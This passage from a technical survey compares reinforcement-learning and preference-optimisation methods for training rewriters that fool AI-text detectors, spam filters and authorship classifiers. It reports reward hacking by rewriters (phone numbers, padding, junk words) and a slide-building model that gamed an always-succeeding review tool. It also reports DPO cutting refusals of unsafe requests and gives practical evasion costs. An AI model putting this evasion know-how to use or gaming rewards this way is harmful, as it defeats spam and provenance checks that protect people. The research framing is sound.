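Replacing the reference model after each round loosens the limit on drift. If each round reached its optimum exactly, it would multiply the previous round's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so five rounds with a beta of 0.1 would end at the same policy as one round with a beta of 0.02. A trainer who wants a firm limit can keep the original reference model throughout, although the survey cites a comparison in which an updated one did better.

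Pedrotti and colleagues measured the effect of a second round, in which the trained model wrote new texts for the rejected half of each pair. The table gives average F1 scores for random pairs. A lower score means the detector did worse.

| Model and texts | MAGE, before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Binoculars, before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
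| Llama, abstracts | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Gemma, news | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gemma, abstracts | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

They conclude that Llama gained little from the second round and Gemma gained more. For these two detectors, the kind of text seems to matter more than the model. In the second round, both models improved on abstracts, but neither improved much on news, where Binoculars was already at or near its minimum. The second round also used pairs that the first had not, so some of the gain on abstracts may come from extra data rather than fresher samples.

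Each round adds computation because the trainer has to generate and score new texts. If the trainer samples new pairs for every batch, DPO needs the classifier throughout training, as GRPO does, and can no longer reuse one set of scores for many training runs.

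## What goes wrong during training?

Some training failures come from the reward and appear whichever algorithm is used. Others come from how a particular algorithm learns, and improving the reward doesn't fix them.

### Rewards that favour the wrong text

Roth and colleagues list 17 behaviours that their T5 rewriter showed during training, from genuine paraphrase to inserting phone numbers. They illustrate each behaviour with the same film review: "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The table shows some of the worst and how many characters each added or removed.

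| Behaviour | Change to the sentence | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stops after "well-intentioned" | −43 |
| Very short sentence | Becomes "safe conduct." | −82 |
| Contradiction | Drops "fails to" | −9 |
| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | +8 |
| Contrast phrases | Adds "although" and "nonetheless" | +22 |
| Padding | Adds "and" six times | +24 |
| Phone numbers | Adds the same number twice | +26 |
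| Repetition | Repeats "entertainment bull's-eye" | +26 |

Adding "nonetheless" to the end of a sentence softens it whatever its true label, so the rewriter could do this to almost every review. The two constraints that Roth and colleagues added target only these phrases and very short sentences. Their 30-character length limit also happens to reject the truncated version here, but the padding and the phone numbers fit within it. Only the models that judge contradiction, similarity and grammar could reject these. Roth and colleagues accept that some exploits get through but argue that the reward can still work as long as the exploits remain limited.

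Very short outputs are a common problem because a text with few words gives a classifier little evidence for the original label. Liu, Agarwal and May added a length penalty to discourage them, but it stops working if an empty output gains more than 0.65 on style. Ranganath and Ramesh include a similarity term to discourage empty or unrelated text.

The weakness a rewriter exploits depends on the classifier. Wong's spam filter only counted words, so the rewriter learned to string together words common in Enron's ordinary business email, such as "consulting", "agenda" and "bids". These lists had nothing to do with the source message, but the filter scored them as so unlikely to be spam that the gain outweighed the similarity penalty. A filter sensitive to word order would have closed this particular loophole.

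Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2024), in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, extended the rule-writing approach. They trained language models to write tweets that a BERT detector would classify as human-written. After studying the logs of early runs, they added 11 rules, including limits on special characters, emojis and repeated words. One rule penalises the placeholder symbol for unknown characters, which might otherwise help a tweet fool the detector. A tweet gets the detector's score only if it satisfies every rule; otherwise, it gets the penalty for the rule it breaks most badly.

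Most of these penalties grow with the size of the violation, so a tweet that only just breaks a rule loses less than one that ignores it. This gives the model more guidance than Roth and colleagues' gate, which assigns every failed rewrite a reward of zero. Strict rules can still stop learning altogether. Schneider and colleagues found that setting thresholds too high left the model unable to earn any reward. One of their rules penalises any tweet that a grammar model rates below 40% acceptable, and they lowered that threshold to 30% for their largest model. Its detector's F1 score then fell from 0.947 to 0.004, further than for any other model, but the writing was worse.

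Switching from PPO to DPO or CPO doesn't fix a reward that omits something important. Liu, Agarwal and May's reward leaves out meaning, and average similarity on Reddit posts fell from 0.754 to 0.733 with DPO and 0.726 with CPO, much as it had with PPO. Each figure comes from a single run.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained a second, imperfect one to imitate it. Optimising too far for the second model's score lowered the stand-in's score. This happened with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates several texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n doesn't train the text generator, so the fault must lie in the score. A rewriter that generates many candidates and keeps the one that best fools the detector runs the same risk at test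 time.

### A penalty too weak to keep the text fluent

The KL penalty should stop the rewriter from producing strange text, but only if beta is large enough. Nicks and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO against one commercial detector at three values of beta. The model's perplexity, again measured on ordinary web pages, was 8.7 before training.

| Beta | Detector's AUROC | Perplexity | Sample continuation |
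|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 9.5 | A plausible scientific abstract |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 10.0 | A plausible scientific abstract |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 29.8 | Nonsense |

All three samples begin with the same words about neuroimaging, but at a beta of 0.05 the text changes subject to "lost" British Army battalions in Singapore and then to a 90th anniversary. Cutting beta from 0.5 to 0.05 lowered the detector's AUROC by only 0.08, from a level already far below chance, so the model lost its fluency while evading the detector only slightly better.

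The formula for the best policy shows why the damage can appear so suddenly. For two rewrites of the same source, one plain and one odd, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\mathrm{odd}}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\mathrm{plain}}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{odd}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\mathrm{plain}}\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{odd}}-r_{\mathrm{plain}}}{\beta}\right)$$

Beta divides the reward inside an exponential, so halving it may change little at one level and produce a lot of odd text at the next. Suppose an odd rewrite is 20 times less likely than a plain one under the reference model but earns 0.6 more reward. With a beta of 0.5, the exponential is about 3.3, so the odd rewrite is still six times less likely than the plain one. With a beta of 0.2, the two are equally likely. With a beta of 0.1, the exponential is about 403, and the odd rewrite becomes about 20 times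 more likely. At 0.05, it is about 8,000 times more likely.

The formula doesn't explain the result at a beta of 5. If the detector's score runs from 0 to 1, the best policy at that beta can't reduce the probability of any text by more than about 18%. Nicks and colleagues elsewhere report an AUROC of 0.57 for this detector before training, so it should have stayed above 0.46. It probably fell further because DPO treated every win as certain and kept widening the gap between winning and losing texts.

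The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain. The paper's comparison of commercial detectors gives an AUROC of 0.57, not 0.16, for a model trained against the same detector and with the same perplexity, 9.5. The rise in perplexity at the lowest beta is clearer, and the sample text is consistent with it.

Policy-gradient training can damage fluency too. In *StealthRL*, perplexity rose more than fivefold. A higher beta is the simplest remedy for either kind of training. Adding a fluency test to the reward also helps, because a large enough gain in evasion will outweigh the KL penalty on odd text.

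### Repetitive output and unlucky seeds

A rewriter can also learn one trick that works and use it everywhere. Roth and colleagues print six successful rewrites of a sentence in which net sales "decreased". All six use "were limited" instead, and they differ only in capital letters, an added "The" and how much of the final figure they keep.

The researchers also counted the different two-word sequences the rewriter produced after each pass over the training data. With random sampling, the count fell markedly as training went on, while with the three kinds of beam search it stayed roughly level. They explain the drop by saying that training concentrates probability on fewer words. Using settings meant to increase variety at test time didn't reliably do so. The strongest diversity setting for beam search produced less varied groups of rewrites than a milder one, probably because many of its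 outputs were garbled in similar ways.

The objective doesn't require this narrowing. In the formula above, two rewrites with equal rewards keep the relative probability they had before training. But a policy-gradient method learns only from the texts it samples. If it samples one of two equally good rewrites first, training makes that rewrite more probable, so it is more likely to be sampled again. A weak KL penalty does little to restore the other's probability.

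In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model produces almost the same output for every input. Wong suggests that this happens when rewards are too rare. A network that drifts into low-scoring text gets one bad score after another, with no sign of which change would help. To make success easier, Wong also trained on only the 10% of spam messages that the filter was least sure about. The word substitutions improved for a while, but the network still collapsed after several passes. In one example, the probability of passing the filter rose from 0.008 to 0.984, but the rewrite ended in "president president ceo".

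The average reward can rise even as the model's behavior collapses. *Learning to Present* (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to build slide presentations with software tools. One tool, meant for reviewing the slides, always reported success, and each successful step earned a small bonus. The average reward rose from −0.93 around step 100 to about −0.1 after step 500, by which time the model did little except call that tool. The paper attributes the collapse to both the bonus and the lack of a KL penalty, since the KL coefficient was set to zero.

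Rules that apply to a whole batch address repetition more directly than the KL penalty does. Schneider and colleagues penalise a batch if more than 10% of its tweets begin with the same word, or more than 10% with a number. When they trained a model to write news articles, the only language rule they kept was the penalty on shared openings.

Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the texts the rewriter samples. Roth and colleagues mention runs that failed to train properly, and even the best-of-three results they report look erratic. On film reviews, raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.85 to 1.15 increased the success rate from 43.2% to 57.7% with mildly diverse beam search, but lowered it from 66.0% to 37.3% with highly diverse beam search. It is hard to see why temperature would have opposite effects, so luck with the seeds probably explains much of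 the difference.

Roth and colleagues suggest using better baselines to reduce the noise in each update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO avoids this source of noise because it computes its loss exactly from a given pair. However, a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

### Chosen texts that become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected rewrites, so training can lower the loss while making the chosen rewrite less likely. Log-ratios of −3 and −8 give the same loss as +2 and −3, but in the first case the chosen rewrite is only a twentieth as likely as it was before training. The lost probability goes to other texts, which the classifier hasn't scored and the loss doesn't include.

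*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each model learned to prefer one word over another. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
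| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |

The first case is harmless because "yes" in another form means the same thing. In the other three, the model learned to prefer one of two similar answers and became more likely to give the opposite answer.

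Language models represent each possible next word as a vector, and training on one pair pushes scores in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. In an invented example, the chosen word "No" is (3, 1), the rejected word "Never" is (4, −1) and a third word, "Yes", is (−3, 1), where the first number measures negativity. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2), because most of the negativity they share cancels out and the remainder points away from it. Each word's score changes by the dot product of its vector with this direction, which is −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". Training widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but it also lowers the score of "No" and raises that of "Yes".

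Longer texts work in a similar way. Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity, which predicts how much a pair will lower the probability of its own chosen text:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_{k}h^{w}_{k},\ \sum_{k'}h^{l}_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k}h^{w}_{k}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_{k'}$ are the vectors the model computes before predicting each token of the chosen and rejected texts. A high score means the model's vectors for the two texts are similar. On a set of general preference data, training on groups of 512 pairs with higher scores always lowered the probability of their chosen texts more. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other barely predicted this drop.

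The most serious failure came in safety training, where models refused fewer unsafe requests after DPO. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each unsafe request and trained models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

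These experiments didn't involve rewriters, but a rewriter's pairs have the same weakness, because both texts are versions of one source and may share nearly all of its content. Training a rewriter to prefer one faithful rewrite over another could therefore raise the probability of a third, less faithful one. This weakness may also help explain why *MASH* got worse results from pairs in which both texts passed as human, since these resemble pairs of two refusals.

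One remedy is to discard pairs whose two responses are similar. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, the refusal rate no longer fell. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rate fell again when they kept more. For a rewriter with 6,000 pairs, keeping 15% would leave only 900.

Another remedy is to add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen text:

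$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ above zero, log-ratios of −3 and −8 no longer give the same loss as +2 and −3. The added term also prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering raised the refusal rate further. CPO, the DPO relative that Liu, Agarwal and May used, already includes such a term. Adding the term keeps all the data, which may matter more when the set of rewrites is small.

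Later papers look for other causes and fixes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a chosen text also raised the probability of texts with a similar meaning, while unrelated texts hardly changed. If lowering the probability of a rejected rewrite has a similar effect, it would also lower the probability of the chosen one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses displacement with two nested levels of optimisation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of drift.

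*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against discarding similar pairs, because they may still carry useful information. Its method tests small changes to the model's weights to find ones that make the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely. The method suits rewriting, where dissimilar pairs may be scarce, but its value for rewriters is untested.

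### Training for too long

Even without a separate reward model, DPO can overoptimise, meaning that its training objective improves while the text gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of beta, using models of three sizes trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human ones.

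As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass over the data. The win rate roughly followed a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results, and the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A trainer can't know these constants before a run, but the curve shows why more training on the same pairs may do harm. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, held up better.

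Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly tracked the quality of the summaries. A falling probability for the chosen text was not a reliable warning either, because quality first improved as that probability fell and worsened only later. The reference model had already learned to imitate the chosen texts, so almost any movement away from it made them less likely. Razin and colleagues' results suggest looking instead at which texts have become more likely. For a rewriter, that means generating new rewrites at regular intervals, checking them with the classifier and reading some of them.

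Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. The pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, and many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour texts outside the data. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

Classifier labels add to the risk of overfitting, because they never disagree and so DPO keeps widening the margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO, which sets a target for the margin instead. In the form that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives, the loss is

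$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-1\right)^2$$

With a beta of 0.1, IPO's loss is zero when the gap between the log-ratios is 10. Gaps of 5 and 15 both give a loss of 0.25, so training shrinks a gap that grows past 10. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and was less prone to overoptimisation. IPO doesn't prevent displacement, though, because log-ratios of −3 for the chosen text and −13 for the rejected one also meet the target. Razin and colleagues saw chosen texts lose probability with IPO as well.

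A different penalty can also limit extreme changes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence and notes a proof that the resulting method resists overoptimisation. For a text that has become 1,000 times as likely, the KL term is about 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000), while the chi-squared term is roughly 1,000. The chi-squared penalty would therefore be much larger for the odd rewrites that a low beta lets through. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead reweights the training data to account for the difference between the current policy and the one that produced the data.

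Fresh samples correct some of these failures. If PPO or GRPO makes a garbled rewrite more likely, the rewriter will soon produce it, and a reward that includes a fluency test will score it low. DPO gets this correction only if the trainer builds new pairs. But if the reward is higher for rewrites with phone numbers, fresh sampling only makes the rewriter start adding them sooner. Running a cautious DPO stage first may not prevent this. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, conservative training on fixed data made reward hacking worse once online training began.

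## Which works better, PPO or DPO?

DPO did better in two studies that trained the same rewriter with both methods, but neither was a fair test of PPO. In larger comparisons on chat and programming tasks, PPO did better when its settings were well chosen. DPO takes less compute to run and much less to tune.

### Hiding an author's identity

Loiseau and colleagues built TAROT from GPT-2-medium, a language model with about 380 million parameters, in a version already trained to simplify text. They trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO, both on Yelp reviews. The reward has two parts:

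$$r(x,y)=\cos\big(\mathrm{GTE}(x),\mathrm{GTE}(y)\big)+1-\cos\big(\mathrm{LUAR}(x),\mathrm{LUAR}(y)\big)$$

GTE and LUAR are embedding models. GTE represents content, and LUAR places texts by the same author close together. A rewrite scores well if it keeps the content and changes the style.

To test the rewriters, Loiseau and colleagues trained two new classifiers on each dataset. The attribution classifier predicts who wrote a text. The utility classifier predicts sentiment for IMDb film reviews, topic for blog posts, and the writer's background for short scholarly essays. Rewriting should lower attribution accuracy while keeping utility accuracy high. Each cell below gives attribution accuracy first and utility accuracy second, in percent.

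| Texts | Original | Simplifier | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 10 authors | 99.78 / 73.51 | 62.50 / 64.51 | 88.89 / 63.54 | 34.74 / 57.14 |
| IMDb, 20 authors | 99.80 / 79.46 | 80.00 / 39.47 | 71.67 / 47.37 | 17.34 / 60.72 |
| Blogs, 10 authors | 61.05 / 46.73 | 32.44 / 40.41 | 29.14 / 35.38 | 23.97 / 24.57 |
| Blogs, 20 authors | 61.14 / 53.80 | 28.28 / 40.10 | 33.62 / 42.30 | 16.42 / 28.39 |
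| Essays, 10 authors | 70.37 / 100 | 26.85 / 90.00 | 35.19 / 90.00 | 22.22 / 86.67 |
| Essays, 20 authors | 42.86 / 86.11 | 21.23 / 75.00 | 17.86 / 72.22 | 16.67 / 64.18 |

DPO hid the author best on all six sets. PPO looks poor compared with the simplifier, because on three sets the attacker identified the author more often after PPO training than before it. Average attribution accuracy is 41.9% for the simplifier, 46.1% for PPO and 21.9% for DPO. DPO lowered average utility by about five points, while PPO did not change it.

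DPO's rewrites also differed more from the source text. On IMDb with 10 authors, BERTScore was 84.50 for PPO and 80.56 for DPO, and DPO's rewrites shared far fewer two-word sequences with their sources. A grammatical acceptability classifier accepted 81.10% of DPO's output and 74.46% of PPO's, compared with 69.31% of the original reviews. Training took 6 to 12 hours with DPO and 15 to 20 with PPO on a 24 GB graphics card.

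### PPO earned more of TAROT's reward

Figures from the same paper suggest that DPO is not better at maximising this reward. Loiseau and colleagues also trained versions on each half of the reward alone, and report the average similarities for every version. The table converts these into rewards, where "style" is one minus the LUAR similarity.

| Trained on | PPO: content | PPO: style | PPO: sum | DPO: content | DPO: style | DPO: sum |
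|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.825 | 0.069 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.085 | 0.823 |
| Content only | 0.993 | 0.025 | 1.018 | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.994 |
| Style only | 0.421 | 0.597 | 1.018 | 0.633 | 0.294 | 0.927 |

PPO reached a higher reward than DPO whether the training reward was for content, style or the sum of the two. With style alone, PPO's reward was twice DPO's, but the outputs shrank to a few words.

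The reward is part of the problem, because adding its two parts favours near-copies and near-empty texts over the useful rewrites in between. A rewriter that copies its source scores exactly 1, which is more than either method reached when trained on both parts. The PPO versions trained on only one part also scored higher on the sum than the version trained on both. Training a rewriter to increase this reward could therefore make it worse at hiding authors.

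DPO largely avoided this problem because TAROT's filter keeps only pairs with nearly equal content scores, so DPO learned to change style with little of the trade-off that PPO faced. Other settings also pushed DPO further from its starting point. Its learning rate was twice PPO's, and its beta was 0.1 while PPO's KL coefficient was 0.2, although the two coefficients don't act in quite the same way. The experiment shows that one DPO recipe hid authors better than one PPO recipe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

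The style scores also give little indication of which features the attacker used. LUAR similarity was nearly the same for PPO (0.931) and DPO (0.915), but attribution accuracy on IMDb with 10 authors was 88.89% for PPO and 34.74% for DPO. The attacker may have relied on subject matter or favourite phrases, which DPO's looser rewrites would also have changed.

The size of the test sets is also uncertain. A tenth of the data should give 2,000 IMDb reviews for 20 authors, but no whole number of correct answers out of 2,000 rounds to 71.67% or 17.34%. PPO's 71.67% and the simplifier's 80.00% fit 43 and 48 correct out of 60. DPO's 17.34% doesn't fit 60, so the two methods may have been tested on different sets of texts. With 60 texts, the margin of error on PPO's figure is about plus or minus 11 points, much too small to explain a gap of 54. Smaller differences are less reliable. A tenth of the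 essays by 10 authors is only about 20 texts, so a single text changes the result by five points.

### Imitating another writer

Liu, Agarwal and May compared PPO, DPO and CPO on Llama-2-7B. The tasks were to rewrite Reddit posts in another user's style and to rewrite English learners' essays to seem written by speakers of a different native language. For Reddit, "fooled" below means the share of author pairs whose rewrites ended up closer to the target author than to the source author. For the essays, it means the share of rewrites that the classifier assigned to the target native language rather than the source language. The joint score combines style change with embedding similarity.

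| Training | Reddit: fooled | Reddit: joint | Essays: fooled | Essays: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.32 | 0.484 | 0.300 | 0.659 |
| PPO | 0.48 | 0.495 | 0.313 | 0.665 |
| DPO | 0.44 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.767 |
| CPO | 0.46 | 0.505 | 0.662 | 0.827 |

On Reddit, the three methods performed similarly, though PPO fooled the style model slightly more often than the others. On the essays, PPO barely improved on its starting point, while DPO fooled the classifier on half the texts and CPO on two thirds. The same classifier supplied the reward and scored the essays, so DPO, unlike in TAROT, did better on what it was trained for.

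CPO, short for contrastive preference optimisation, comes from work on machine translation. It removes the reference model from DPO's loss and adds a term that rewards imitating the chosen text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

CPO uses the least memory of the three because it doesn't load a reference model, but it also has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. On the essays, CPO's rewrites were slightly less similar to the source than DPO's (0.897 against 0.915).

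People did not notice the gain in style. After seeing three examples in each style, they picked the target style for 54% of CPO's rewrites and 52% of rewrites from the model before CPO training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People find it hard to recognise a writer's native language, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the imitation. But it suggests that CPO learned cues that matter more to the classifier than to readers.

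The study by Liu, Agarwal and May put PPO at a disadvantage to DPO. They tried four values of beta for DPO but only one KL coefficient for PPO. On the essays, they trained DPO and CPO for ten passes over the data and PPO for six. Each result also comes from a single training run, and their significance tests resample only the test texts, so they don't measure how much results would vary between runs.

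The PPO settings also closely match TAROT's. Both studies used the same software library and a KL coefficient of 0.2, and their learning rates differed by only 4%. If those settings work badly for rewriting, the two disappointing PPO results have the same cause and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Nicks and colleagues offer a third, weaker piece of evidence. They tried general-purpose reinforcement learning with detector scores directly as rewards and found the results "much worse" than with DPO. They don't give figures or name the algorithm, so the remark mainly shows that DPO was easier for them to get working.

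### Chat and programming tasks

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show how much PPO's settings can matter in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They trained Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter programming model, on problems with automatic tests. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of five programs worked. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above.

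| Training | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Plus normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Plus larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Plus a moving reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% |

The first change rescales the advantages to a common mean and spread. The last slowly updates the reference model toward the policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold back a model that has improved a lot. PPO halved the model's success on easy problems without these changes, but with them it beat both the starting model and iterative DPO.

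Batch size is the detail most likely to matter for rewriters. PPO made results worse here with batches of 64, while TAROT used batches of 16 and Liu, Agarwal and May used at most 32. Rewards are much rarer in programming problems than in rewriting, so the same threshold may not apply. But small batches give noisy updates in both tasks, so larger ones are worth trying before concluding that PPO suits rewriting badly.

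Xu and colleagues also found that PPO did better on conversation. When GPT-4 compared answers from two versions of Llama-2-7B, it chose the PPO-trained version's answer 42% of the time and the DPO-trained version's 30%, with the rest tied. PPO didn't always help, though, as the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 29.4% of introductory problems after PPO, slightly fewer than the 30.0% it solved before training.

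DPO's weakness in this study depended heavily on where its preference pairs came from. In safety training, the share of safe answers was only 55.4% when the starting model had learned from text quite different from the pairs. It rose to 71.8% when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the preference data. Two rounds of training on fresh pairs, in which the model generated its own answers and a reward model ranked them, raised the share to 99.7%. That was about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but DPO's answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

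TAROT and the style-transfer study both sampled their pairs from the model they were about to train, so they avoided the worst of this mismatch. A second round of training, on pairs sampled from the newly trained model, can further improve evasion. Nicks and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, to write stories that the commercial detector Originality would classify as human-written. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 89% of the stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after the second.

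Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller advantage for PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model on five preference datasets, using the same labelled data for both methods. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average across a broad set of benchmarks. It was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.3 better on safety, but 2.5 worse on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 preference datasets, average scores after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

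In that study, PPO learned from a reward model trained on the preference pairs, and errors in that model may have reduced PPO's advantage. A rewriter gets its score directly from the target classifier, much as a programming model gets its reward from tests, so Xu and colleagues' programming results are the closer parallel in this respect. They are still a poor guide in another respect, because a program must be exactly right, whereas a competent paraphraser often produces rewrites that partly succeed and give DPO a direction for improvement.

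### Comparisons that include GRPO

GRPO has largely replaced PPO in recent work on language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the default in most open-source training software and says it often outperforms PPO.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) compared GRPO with PPO on models that call software tools in several languages. With the same reward and training budget, GRPO filled in arguments in the right language 81.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for PPO. It got the whole call right 66.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for PPO. The paper attributes GRPO's advantage to comparing several attempts at the same prompt. That explanation would also apply to rewriting, since some source texts are much harder to disguise than others.

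DPO did slightly better than GRPO in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a model to write plans for an agent. The agent succeeded on 21% of instructions with DPO (166 unsolved) and 18% with GRPO (175 unsolved). A difference of nine among roughly 210 instructions could easily be chance. The paper argues that DPO suited the task because the planner only had to rank plans for the same instruction, while the size of the rewards varied a lot between instructions. But GRPO also removes most of that variation by rescaling rewards within each group, so the explanation isn't fully convincing.

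*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that GRPO can suffer from entropy collapse, in which the policy settles on a few outputs and stops exploring. This risk matters for rewriters because they already tend to repeat one successful trick. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) points out that GRPO is convenient when rewards are comparable within a prompt, as they are for a rewriter, because the same classifier scores every version of a source.

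### Memory, queries and tuning

The methods differ in what must stay in memory during training and in how long they need the classifier.

| Method | Models in memory besides the policy | When the classifier is needed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reference model, value network, classifier | Throughout training |
| GRPO | Reference model, classifier | Throughout training |
| DPO, fixed pairs | Reference model | Before training |
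| CPO, fixed pairs | None | Before training |

Some setups need less local memory than usual. A classifier accessed through a paid API uses none, and a trainer using DPO can compute the reference model's probabilities once and then unload the model.

DPO also saves time because it doesn't generate text during training. On Reddit posts, Liu, Agarwal and May ran PPO for 29 hours on two graphics cards. DPO took four hours on one card to generate data and eight hours on two cards to train. The totals were 58 card-hours for PPO and 20 for DPO. On the essays, they were 80 and 37.

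The number of classifier queries depends more on the design than on the algorithm. Nicks and colleagues found that 10,000 queries, enough for 5,000 pairs, meaningfully lowered a strong detector's performance. In the DEPO experiments, Wang and colleagues made three passes over 1,000 texts with eight rewrites each, or about 24,000 scored rewrites. That is a tenth of the 240,000 that Ranganath and Ramesh used for a rewriter of the same size, and fewer than the 60,000 texts in Nicks and colleagues' largest main DPO runs.

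Tuning favors DPO because a trainer can reuse one set of scored pairs to test any number of betas and learning rates, while every new run of PPO or GRPO generates new rewrites that must be scored. Nicks and colleagues put the cost of fewer than 10,000 queries to a commercial detector at under $150 in most cases, or roughly 1.5 cents each. At that price, scoring one run the size of DEPO's would cost about $360, and nine runs about $3,240. Scoring 5,000 pairs for DPO would cost $150, whether the trainer tried one setting or nine. The added cost of tuning matters most for PPO, which seems to need the most tuning.

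DPO is therefore the better first choice when queries are expensive or tuning time is short. The case for GRPO is stronger when the classifier runs locally, because GRPO keeps learning from the rewriter's current mistakes and has no value network to train. A well-tuned PPO might match or beat GRPO, but the rewriting studies give no evidence of that.

### When selection is enough

A trainer can also skip training, sample many rewrites from an ordinary paraphraser and keep the one that best fools the classifier. If each rewrite succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

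$$1-(1-p)^N$$

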